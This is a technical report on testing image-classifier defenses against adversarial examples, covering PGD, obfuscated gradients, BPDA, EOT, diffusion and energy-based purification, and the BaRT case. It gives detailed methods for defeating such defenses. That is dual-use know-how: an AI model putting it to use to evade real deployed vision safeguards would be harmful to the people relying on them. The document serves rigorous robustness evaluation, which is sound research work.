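# Scaling attack budgets when testing adversarial defenses with EOT and BPDA

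## Background: what a robustness test measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The textbook case is a photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong class because of changes too faint for a person to see. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which they test by attacking the defended model and counting how many inputs it still classifies correctly. Most of these attacks use gradients, the derivatives that show how the model's error would change if a given pixel became slightly lighter or darker.

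Some defenses are randomized, and others contain an operation that has no useful derivative. An ordinary gradient attack can fail on both, whether or not the defense is robust. To attack these defenses, evaluators can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the defense's randomness, and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces missing or useless gradients with approximations. These techniques often need more computation than an ordinary attack, and the amount an evaluator uses can change whether a defense appears robust.

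### What the attacker may change and know

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, may change and knows. In the tests described here, the attacker usually wants any wrong label. The perturbation bound, ε (epsilon), limits the change. For images, the usual choice is the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") bound, which means the attacker cannot modify any individual pixel by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

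The running example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each of an image's 3,072 color values by up to eight levels. The bound is meant to keep the correct label fixed, since a picture of a cat changed this little still shows a cat. The main alternative, the ℓ2 bound, limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each value. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect either limit, but they argue that a model that fails inside such a bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

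The standard assumption about the attacker's knowledge is white-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as knowing the classifier's architecture and weights and the full defense. If the defense is randomized, the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the ones the defense will draw. The assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. Under this principle, the defender may keep fresh random numbers secret, much like an encryption key, but can't rely on the secrecy of a single random vector added to every output, because an attacker can compare outputs and subtract it.

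Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack.

### Projected gradient descent

The default attack in this setting is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it was in some sense the strongest attack one could build from gradients alone. It repeats one update:

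xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, f is the model and y is the correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to y. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each color value in the image. The sign function discards the size of each entry and keeps only its direction, so a step moves each color value by α, the step size, in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image or left the valid range. (The loss goes up, so "descent" is a slightly odd name. It refers to descent on the negative of the loss.)

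With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the attacker may move a color value of 100 anywhere between 92 and 108. PGD normally starts from a random point inside the bound, so the attack might begin at 105. If the gradient entry stays positive, the first step gives 107 and the second gives 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The attacker takes N such steps, each applied to the whole image.

N matters even for a plain network with no randomness. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples (adversarial training) and then attacked it at ε = 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With the same network and ε, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under twenty.

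### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Evaluators want to know the share of test images that the model classifies correctly at *every* point within ε. They cannot check every point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so they check the points that an attack finds. An image that is safe everywhere is also safe at those points, so the measured robust accuracy cannot be lower than the true figure, but it may be much higher.

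This makes the evidence lopsided. One misclassified image inside the bound proves a weakness, and anyone can verify it. A search that comes back empty may reflect a strong defense or a poor search, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high score from a standard set of attacks does not distinguish between the two. (A random defense complicates the counting, since an image can fail once through bad luck alone.)

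Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, show formally why testing with a particular attack can overestimate robustness. Ordinary test accuracy is an unbiased estimate, so using more test images tends to bring it closer to the true value. The loss under a particular attack is biased downward from the worst-case loss, which makes the defense look stronger than it is, and using more test images doesn't remove that bias. They call the gap between the two losses the model's "obscurity" to that attack. To see how large it could get, they attacked published defenses with a method that needs no gradients and instead estimates slopes by making small random changes to the input. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defense that redraws the image before classifying it, fell from 75% to under 10% on CIFAR-10. A denoising defense fell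 from 75% to 0% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These lower figures are also upper bounds, so a stronger attack might reduce PixelDefend's accuracy further.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. A mathematical proof can do this for some networks by giving a lower bound on robust accuracy. But such proofs cover only the specific images examined, often require a network built for the purpose, and tend to guarantee far less robustness than the best unproven defenses appear to have. For most defenses, evaluators must therefore rely on attacks.

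### Obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking can make a gradient attack's failure particularly misleading, because adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defense, and they found three kinds.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, typically because the defense includes a step that has no derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged, and a digit flips only when the value crosses a threshold, so there is no slope for an attack to follow. Combined with adversarial training, the defense kept 80% accuracy against an attack its proposers had designed for it. Athalye and colleagues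 cut that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

*Stochastic gradients* change from one run to the next because the defense is random. One defense rescaled each image to a random size and padded it with zeros in a random position. A gradient computed for one size and position may be wrong for another. Its designers tried an attack on a small fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimized over the whole distribution of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%.

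*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defense runs a network many times, feeding each output back in. Differentiating through these runs multiplies many factors together, and the product can become extremely small or large. PixelDefend has this problem. Its proposers claimed 46% accuracy with an ordinarily trained classifier and thought it impractical to attack through the whole defense. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 9%. Uesato and colleagues, who had started from a different baseline and used a different attack, also reduced accuracy to below 10%.

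Gradient masking often has symptoms. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, or random guessing may find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks found none. Attackers who cannot see inside the model may also do better than those who can. In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, for example, adversarial examples made using another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Another symptom is an attack that still fails when ε is very large, since unlimited changes to the input should reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%.

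These examples come from a case study that made the problem widely known. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The nine were the papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, plus one that proposed a way to detect adversarial examples but did not present it as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. By their count, Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

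| Technique | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Data set and bound | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations (e.g. JPEG compression) | Shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
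| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST (handwritten digits), ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

The figures are for each defense alone, without any adversarial training that its proposers may have added, and 0.031 is 8/255 as a decimal. Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, was only partly broken. It scored 55% only because it does this replacement imperfectly. Adversarial examples exist among the images that the network can produce, so a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged and score 0%.

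### How purification works

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are early forms of purification, in which a generative model cleans the input before it reaches the classifier. Purification is appealing partly because it doesn't require retraining an existing classifier. Later purification methods use stronger generative models and many more steps.

One family of defenses uses diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the input and then removes it. The noisy image is √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where x is the input, z is random Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level rises. There must be enough noise to hide the attacker's faint pattern, but not so much that the diffusion model can't rebuild what the image showed. On a scale where 1 is pure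 noise, the main CIFAR-10 test against ℓ∞ attacks adds noise up to 0.1 and removes it in steps of 0.001. This takes about 100 runs of the network for each image, with fresh noise at each step.

The other family uses energy-based models. Such a model assigns each image a number, its energy U, which is low for images that resemble the training data. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, purify an image by repeating the Langevin update:

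Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ − (τ²/2) ∇U(Xₖ) + τZₖ

The middle term moves the image toward lower energy. The last term adds random noise Zₖ, and τ sets the size of both. After enough updates, the image loses the attacker's pattern, though it still resembles its class for many updates. Up to 100 updates gave almost no protection, the benefit leveled off at around 2,000, and the defense uses 1,500.

Both families of purification can obfuscate gradients, even though each step is differentiable. The chain of steps is long enough for gradients to vanish or explode, and the noise makes each run different. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows three visibly different purified versions of one image. Ordinary differentiation also needs a lot of memory, because it stores the intermediate results of every step. For one diffusion model that takes up 2 GB, *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation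 Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) puts the memory needed at up to 25 GB after five denoising steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used ordinary differentiation on an energy-based defense and could fit no more than 150 of its 1,500 steps on their graphics processor.

Evaluators therefore relied on approximate gradients, and their scores were upper bounds on robust accuracy. Hill and colleagues measured 54.90% robust accuracy for their defense with an attack that combined BPDA and EOT. Du and colleagues computed the exact gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and reported 6.08%. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the second is for a retrained model with smoother internal functions, tested on 510 images. But the older style of attack left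 49.80% robust accuracy on that same model.

### The perturbation bound is not the attack budget

Much of the literature calls ε a "perturbation budget", which is easy to confuse with the budget of computation an attack may use. Scionis and colleagues call ε the "perturbation budget" and the number of forward and backward passes through the model the "query budget". In this report, "attack budget" always means computation, which covers the number of steps, restarts and random samples per step, and the computation needed for each gradient.

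A larger ε tests a different claim, because the model has to withstand larger perturbations, so a lower score at 16/255 does not contradict a claim about 8/255. A larger attack budget tests the same claim more stringently. A defender therefore cannot set the attack budget as part of the threat model, as they can with ε. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation, such as a cap of a few thousand steps. They argue that if two defenses are otherwise equally robust, but finding an adversarial example takes one second against the first and ten against the second, the extra time does not make the second more robust.

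Purification greatly increases the computation an attack needs. A 20-step PGD attack on an undefended classifier needs 20 gradients per image. Hill and colleagues used 50 attack steps, and at each step they purified 15 copies of the image with 1,500 Langevin updates per copy. One run on one image therefore takes about 1.1 million updates unless the attack succeeds early, and they restarted the attack five times. Evaluating the CIFAR-10 test set once took them about two and a half days on four GPUs, even though they did not differentiate through the purification.

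## Replacing a gradient that is missing or useless

Hill and colleagues avoided differentiating through the purification by computing the gradient as though the Langevin updates had returned the image unchanged. This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in their 2018 case study.

### Treating the defense as the identity

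Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass sends the image through every operation in order and ends with the loss. The backward pass goes through the same operations in reverse and multiplies their derivatives together, following the chain rule. If one operation has a derivative of zero, the whole product is zero.

Write d for the defensive step and f for the classifier behind it, so that the defended model computes f(d(x)). The chain rule gives

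∇ₓ L(f(d(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), with u = d(x)

Here u is the cleaned image. J(x), the Jacobian, is a table of derivatives showing how much each color value of the cleaned image would change if a given color value of the input changed slightly. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Identity BPDA replaces this table with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. That amounts to assuming that raising one input value raises the same value of the cleaned image by the same amount and changes nothing else. The formula shrinks to

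∇ₓ L(f(d(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), with u = d(x)

In each iteration, the attacker runs the real defense d, computes the classifier's ordinary gradient at the cleaned image, and uses it to take a PGD step from the *uncleaned* image. This requires being able to run d but not to differentiate it.

Athalye and colleagues justify this by arguing that a step d that cleans an image has to return something close to its input, or the classifier would no longer recognize the picture. Since d(x) ≈ x, they take the derivative of d to be close to the derivative of x, which is 1. They used this version against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which stores each color with fewer levels.

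The trick comes from training networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. In a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton proposed treating such a neuron's threshold as the identity in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named this the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. They warned that the estimate is biased, and that although it has the right sign for a single layer of these neurons, this is not guaranteed through several layers.

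### A worked example

Suppose the input is a single number x, which the defense rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The loss rises with the rounded value, and the model errs once that value exceeds 0.7. The attack starts at x = 0.60. Every number between 0.375 and 0.625 rounds to 0.50, so a slight change to x doesn't change the loss, and the true gradient is zero. Ordinary PGD would therefore stay at 0.60.

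Identity BPDA uses the slope of the loss at the rounded value, 0.50. That slope is positive, so the attack moves x upward. With a step size of 0.02, it goes like this:

| Steps taken | x | Rounded value | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Correct |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | Correct |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | Wrong |

An evaluator who stopped after one step would have counted this input as robust. The loss is exactly the same at 0.62 as at 0.60, so the evaluator could not have told from it that more steps would change the result.

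The identity is a wrong estimate of the derivative nearly everywhere here, because its slope is 1 where rounding has a slope of 0. It works because it describes what rounding does over longer distances: as x climbs from 0 to 1, so does the rounded value. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) offers a way to make this precise by interpreting a substitute gradient as the true gradient of a noisy version of the network. In the rounding example, suppose we add uniform random noise between −0.125 and 0.125 to x before rounding. If x is 0.60, the sum passes 0.625 and rounds to 0.75 in 40% of draws, and it rounds to 0.50 in the rest, so the average rounded value is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60. The average equals x wherever x starts, so its slope is exactly 1, and identity BPDA therefore follows the true slope of the defense averaged over this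 noise.

### The general case

Some operations, such as thermometer encoding, are very different from the identity function. For these, the attacker picks a differentiable function g that approximates the operation, runs the real operation on the forward pass, and uses the derivatives of g on the backward pass. The other layers keep their exact derivatives.

On a ten-level thermometer scale, the k-th digit is 1 when x exceeds k/10. Athalye and colleagues replaced this digit with x − k/10, limited to the range 0 to 1. For x = 0.66, the original digits are 1111110000, and the substitute gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The first six entries now have a slope that an attack can follow. On a model without adversarial training, the attack in the defense's original evaluation left 50% accuracy at the usual bound of 0.031, while BPDA left 1% at the smaller bound of 0.015.

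It matters that g replaces the defense only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective and the attack on PixelDefend failed completely. If g is the identity, for example, using it on both passes removes the defense from the calculation, so the attack targets the bare classifier. It then finds a pattern that fools the classifier on an uncleaned image, the kind of pattern the defense was built to remove. In the rounding example, the attacker would also misjudge 0.64 as safe because it is below 0.7, although the real defense rounds it up to 0.75.

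Using a substitute on the forward pass does less harm when it closely matches the real operation. *TAFIM* (2021) trains a network to add protective perturbations to photographs of faces. To make those perturbations survive JPEG compression, it compared several substitutes for JPEG's rounding. A smooth curve used on both passes worked best, and the same curve used only on the backward pass worked about as well.

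BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass, but each step still follows a slightly wrong gradient. According to Athalye and colleagues, it therefore often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, so that the errors average out. In their case study, they ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many each attack needed to converge. Step counts in more recent evaluations vary a good deal. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests a purifier with identity BPDA and runs both 20 and 200 steps, citing the approximate gradient as the reason. *DIGN* (2026) tests a defense built from noise, a filter and trained adapters. Its attack treats the filter as the identity, uses exact gradients for the adapters, and switches the noise off while searching. After 20 steps, the defense kept 75.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It kept 75.69% against an attack that uses no gradients, which is some reassurance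 because a poor gradient substitute can't mislead that attack. But *DIGN* reports no BPDA run longer than 20 steps, so it's hard to tell whether 20 were enough.

### Choosing the substitute

Several approximations besides the identity can replace rounding. One is a cubic curve, which adds the cube of the difference between the input and the nearest whole number to that whole number. *TAFIM* uses the smooth curve x − sin(2πx)/(2π). Both curves are flat at whole numbers and steepen toward the halfway points, where rounding jumps. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes a third option from image compression research, which replaces rounding during training with random noise as wide as one rounding interval.

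When scaled to quarters, the cubic has a slope of 0.48 at x = 0.60 and the sine curve has a slope of 1.81, compared with 1 for the identity. These differences don't matter in the worked example, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and all three slopes are positive. They can matter for JPEG, which rounds the strengths of wave patterns that each cover 64 pixels. The gradient for one pixel then combines contributions from many rounded quantities, and the relative sizes of those contributions can decide its sign. The cubic and the sine curve also have zero slope at exactly 0.50, so they give no direction to an attack that starts there, while the identity still does.

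The identity has weaknesses too. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) analyzed a small network whose neurons switch between off and on. If the backward pass treats the switch as a ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the update points downhill on average and training makes progress. The identity doesn't guarantee this, and in CIFAR experiments a poor choice of substitute made training unstable. These results are about adjusting a network's weights rather than an attack's inputs, and JPEG compression is much closer to the identity than an on/off switch is. Still, they show that a substitute can fail even if its slope is positive everywhere.

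When no convenient formula exists, the attacker can train a neural network to imitate the operation and differentiate the network instead. In the best-documented case, this was the worst choice, although it sounds like the most faithful one.

### The learned substitute that failed on BaRT

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining many weak defenses into a strong one. The defense, BaRT, applies randomly selected transformations to each image, such as blurring, swirling, cropping and JPEG compression, in random order and with random settings. The team's own account, NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, describes 25 transformations, with up to ten applied to an image. The team could reliably defeat each one on its own. With ten at a time, the defended model still classified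 36% of ImageNet photographs correctly under attack, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network. The claimed 24-fold improvement comes from this comparison.

Some of the transformations have no usable derivative, so the team trained substitute networks. Each network received the image, the coordinates of every pixel and the random settings drawn for the transformation. The team expected functions with similar outputs to have similar gradients.

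Training a network to match a function's outputs does little to constrain the network's slopes. BPDA uses only those slopes, so a close match in outputs doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. For example, x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet its slope varies between −9 and 11.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested how much this mattered. BaRT's code and weights were not public, so they rebuilt the defense with advice from its creators and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each image went through ten transformations. They then attacked the model with 40 PGD steps of 4/255 within a bound of 16/255, averaging gradients over the randomness, and varied only how the gradient passed back through the transformations. They ran these attacks with nearly all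 of BaRT's transformations, then with only the differentiable ones, where the exact gradient is available for comparison.

| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained networks (identity for a few) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for all | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, trained networks elsewhere | 25.24% | not applicable |
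| Exact for all | not applicable | 26.06% |

The right-hand column is the cleaner comparison because the model, the number of steps and the bound are the same throughout. The substitute networks alone account for 39 percentage points of apparent robustness there. The identity ignores the transformations entirely on the backward pass, but it still beat networks trained to imitate them, by 16 points in one column and 24 in the other.

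Sitawarin and colleagues offer four possible causes, which they did not test separately.

- The networks were too limited. With six small convolutional layers, an output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 11 positions away. The images were 224 pixels wide, and a crop followed by enlargement can move a pixel much farther than that.
- Training may have stopped at a poor solution.
- The networks learned from untouched photographs, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered.
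- The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all ten transformations together, so one bad factor can ruin the product.

The last cause would explain how the attack could beat each transformation on its own but struggle against ten combined. Bengio and colleagues had pointed out the same problem for several layers of neurons. In a poster on the same work, Sitawarin and colleagues state that the error grows with the number of transformations.

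The usual check on a trained substitute would not have caught the problem. Every network reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. If color values run from 0 to 1, this allows a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 levels, which is more than the 16 levels by which the attacker was allowed to change each value.

These figures show that the attack behind the 36% was weak and that the true figure is probably a good deal lower, but they don't give a corrected score for the original BaRT because the data set and trained model were different. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend building random defenses only from differentiable transformations, so that evaluators can use exact gradients. They followed this advice in their own defense by replacing rounding with the cubic curve, so that the forward and backward passes match. They later broke that defense with an improved attack.

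### Why the identity fits filters better than diffusion

BPDA, the attack that broke PixelDefend, can still work when a defense runs a long computation. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studied models that first fit a small network to each image and then classify that network's parameters. Ordinary attacks could not easily get a useful gradient through the fitting. BPDA treated the fitting as the identity on the backward pass and, with five random restarts, lowered accuracy substantially on two sets of small grayscale images. The same approach only partly broke Defense-GAN, which also runs an optimization on each image.

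Attacks on diffusion purifiers have used the identity mainly to save computation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, proposed SSNI, a purifier that adjusts the amount of noise to each image. They attribute the use of identity BPDA to the time and memory that exact gradients would take, which has no bearing on whether the approximation is any good. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* says that a truly effective substitute is hard to find.

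*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) presents maps of how different purifiers change a clean image. Two simple filters and JPEG compression largely preserved the image's structure and stayed close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that identity BPDA suits filters and compression but does not describe what a diffusion purifier does.

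The explanation is plausible, but these maps are limited evidence for it. They cover a single image, and they show how far the output is from the input. BPDA depends instead on how the output changes when the input changes, and the rounding example shows that the distance between them does not determine this.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues shifted every color value up or down at random by 16/255, using five random patterns, and measured how each purifier's output changed, averaging ten runs to reduce the effect of the purifier's own randomness. At some locations the output barely moved, and at others it moved the same way whether the input had gone up or down. Stronger purifiers tended to have more of these unresponsive locations. Identity BPDA assumes that the output follows the input everywhere, so at these locations it gives the attacker a direction that the output won't follow.

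Their attack results mostly fit. They used identity BPDA with EOT to make adversarial images, with a bound of 4/255, against a three-step diffusion purifier, then fed the same images to eight other purifiers. The images fooled the classifier 77.6% and 81.8% of the time behind the two filters, 54.2% behind JPEG compression, and only 15.8% behind DiffPure. SSNI is an exception, because it is also a diffusion purifier but 64.0% of the images fooled the classifier behind it, more than behind JPEG compression.

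DiffPure's low figure depended at least partly on the gradient the attacker used, not just on how well DiffPure cleans images. When Wang and colleagues took gradients through the three-step purifier instead of treating it as the identity, with the same number of steps and the same bound, the attack's success rate against DiffPure rose to 63.6%.

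## Averaging gradients over a random defense

BPDA deals with a gradient that is missing or useless, but a random defense's gradient also changes every time it runs. With DiffPure, for example, a perturbation that fools the classifier on one run may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore optimizes the perturbation against the average loss over all the runs the defense might make.

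### The objective and its gradient

Write d(x, z) for the cleaned image, where z stands for all the random numbers that the defense draws during one run. EOT looks for the x inside the perturbation bound that maximizes

E_z[ L(f(d(x, z)), y) ]

Here E_z means the average over all possible draws, weighted by their probabilities. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a diffusion purifier, but the attacker can estimate its gradient from a few draws:

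∇ₓ E_z[ L(f(d(x, z)), y) ] = E_z[ ∇ₓ L(f(d(x, z)), y) ] ≈ (1/H_adv) Σₕ ∇ₓ L(f(d(x, zₕ)), y)

H_adv is the number of draws, or attack replicates, and the attacker makes new ones at every step.

The equality holds because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. Suppose a defense picks one of four equally likely patterns, and the slopes of the loss for some color value are 3, −1, 2 and 0. The expected loss is a quarter of the sum of the four losses, so its slope is a quarter of the sum of the four slopes, which is 1. An attacker who draws a single pattern will get a slope of 1 on average, but half the time the slope will be either −1, which has the wrong sign, or 0, which gives no direction. Averaging several draws tends to bring the estimate closer to 1.

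The same reasoning applies to continuous noise if the distribution of z does not depend on the image and the loss for each draw does not jump as x changes. A diffusion purifier normally meets both conditions, but rounding violates the second. In the earlier example of rounding with added uniform noise, the average rounded value rises with a slope of 1, but each draw has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so averaging even a million of those slopes gives 0. EOT therefore can't replace BPDA, and an attack on a defense that is random and non-differentiable needs both.

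### Origin in physical objects

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial examples that work in the physical world, where ordinary ones often fail once the camera moves or the light changes, rather than to attack defenses. They treated the viewpoint as the random transformation and looked for a surface pattern that would fool the classifier on average over many viewpoints.

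For 3D objects, "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" rendered each picture with a randomly drawn camera distance, rotation, lighting and background. Once these are fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of the colors on the object's surface plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Each step of the attack averaged the loss over 40 poses. Rendering took a lot of computation, so the attack reused up to 80% of the poses from one step to the next. For objects meant to be printed, the paper also simulated camera noise and the printer's color errors.

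They then 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and correctly labeled it a turtle twice. The classifier also labeled a baseball as an espresso, the intended label, in 59 of 100 photographs.

An attack on a random defense has the same structure, except that the defender supplies the randomness. It is easier in one respect because the attacker usually knows exactly how a purifier draws its noise, while Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues had to approximate the physical world.

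### Averaging losses or averaging logits

Papers use the name EOT for different ways of attacking the average, which differ in where the averaging happens. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities, and the loss depends on the probability of the correct class.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues average at the end of this chain. They maximize the average log-probability of the class they want, which amounts to averaging losses. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also defines EOT as an average of the gradients of separate losses. Athalye and colleagues' 2018 case study writes the objective as the average of the classifier's output probabilities, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) uses the average probability of the correct class in its theoretical analysis. Hill and colleagues average earlier, at the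 logits, and compute a single loss from the result. Du and colleagues also define their target using averaged logits.

All three versions give PGD the same step when there is one draw, but they weight the draws differently when there are several. Suppose a two-class classifier uses the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit, so a negative margin means an error. Suppose three draws have margins of 4, 0 and −4. The table shows how strongly each draw's margin affects the objective, before dividing by the number of draws.

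| What the attack works on | Margin 4 (correct) | Margin 0 (undecided) | Margin −4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the losses | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Average probability of the correct class | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Loss of the averaged logits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging losses gives the most weight to random draws that already fool the classifier. Averaging probabilities gives the most weight to draws near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the prediction. Averaging logits gives all draws the same weight.

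The right version for an evaluation depends on how the defense computes its prediction. Hill and colleagues define their defended classifier as the one that averages logits over infinitely many purifications, so an attack on averaged logits targets the quantity the defense uses. Averaging logits makes the estimated gradient slightly biased, because the expected loss of a small-sample average differs from the loss of the true average, but the bias shrinks as H_adv grows.

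### One BPDA+EOT update

Hill and colleagues' main attack combines this average with identity BPDA. If u₁ to u_H are the cleaned copies of the current image, with H = H_adv, the combined gradient is

Δ(x, y) = (1/H_adv) Σₕ ∇_{uₕ} L( (1/H_adv) Σⱼ f(uⱼ), y )

The inner sum averages the logits, and the outer sum averages the gradients at the cleaned copies. Identity BPDA then applies the averaged gradient to the uncleaned image.

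In each update with the CIFAR-10 settings, the attacker purifies 15 copies of the current image, each with its own noise. The classifier outputs ten logits for each purified copy, and the attacker averages them across the copies. If the highest average belongs to a wrong class, the attacker checks the image again with 150 new purifications and ends the attack if the prediction is still wrong. Otherwise, the attacker computes the loss from the averaged logits and backpropagates it through the classifier to each purified copy, which produces 15 gradients with 3,072 entries each.

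Suppose one color value was 100 in the original image and is now 104. Nine of its 15 gradient entries are positive and six are negative, and their average is positive, so the attack raises the value by the step size of 2 levels, to 106. The attack follows the sign of the average, so a few large negative entries could have outweighed the nine positive ones and lowered the value instead. The formula divides by H_adv once more than the chain rule requires, but this doesn't change the step, because it rescales every entry equally and PGD uses only the signs.

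A full-gradient attack follows the same steps but also differentiates through the purification of each copy. Du and colleagues do this with 20 replicates.

### How often the sign is right

The average gradient is less accurate when the gradient varies more between draws. If the gradient for one color value has a standard deviation of σ across draws, its average over H_adv independent draws has a standard error of σ/√H_adv. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many draws.

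PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true mean gradient is 0.2 and the standard deviation of each sample is 1. If the sampling noise is roughly normal, the average of H_adv samples has the right sign with probability Φ(0.2 · √H_adv), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Attack replicates (H_adv) | Standard error | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 58% |
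| 5 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 98% |

A single draw is barely better than chance here. Going from 1 draw to 20 adds 23 percentage points, and the next 80 draws add 17. A color value with a mean gradient of 0.02 would need 100 times as many draws to reach the same percentages, but changing it also affects the loss less. Measured attacks get stronger with more draws. *DRIFT* (2025), for example, reports lower robust accuracy at every ε as H_adv rises from 5 to 20.

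### Why noisy steps can still succeed

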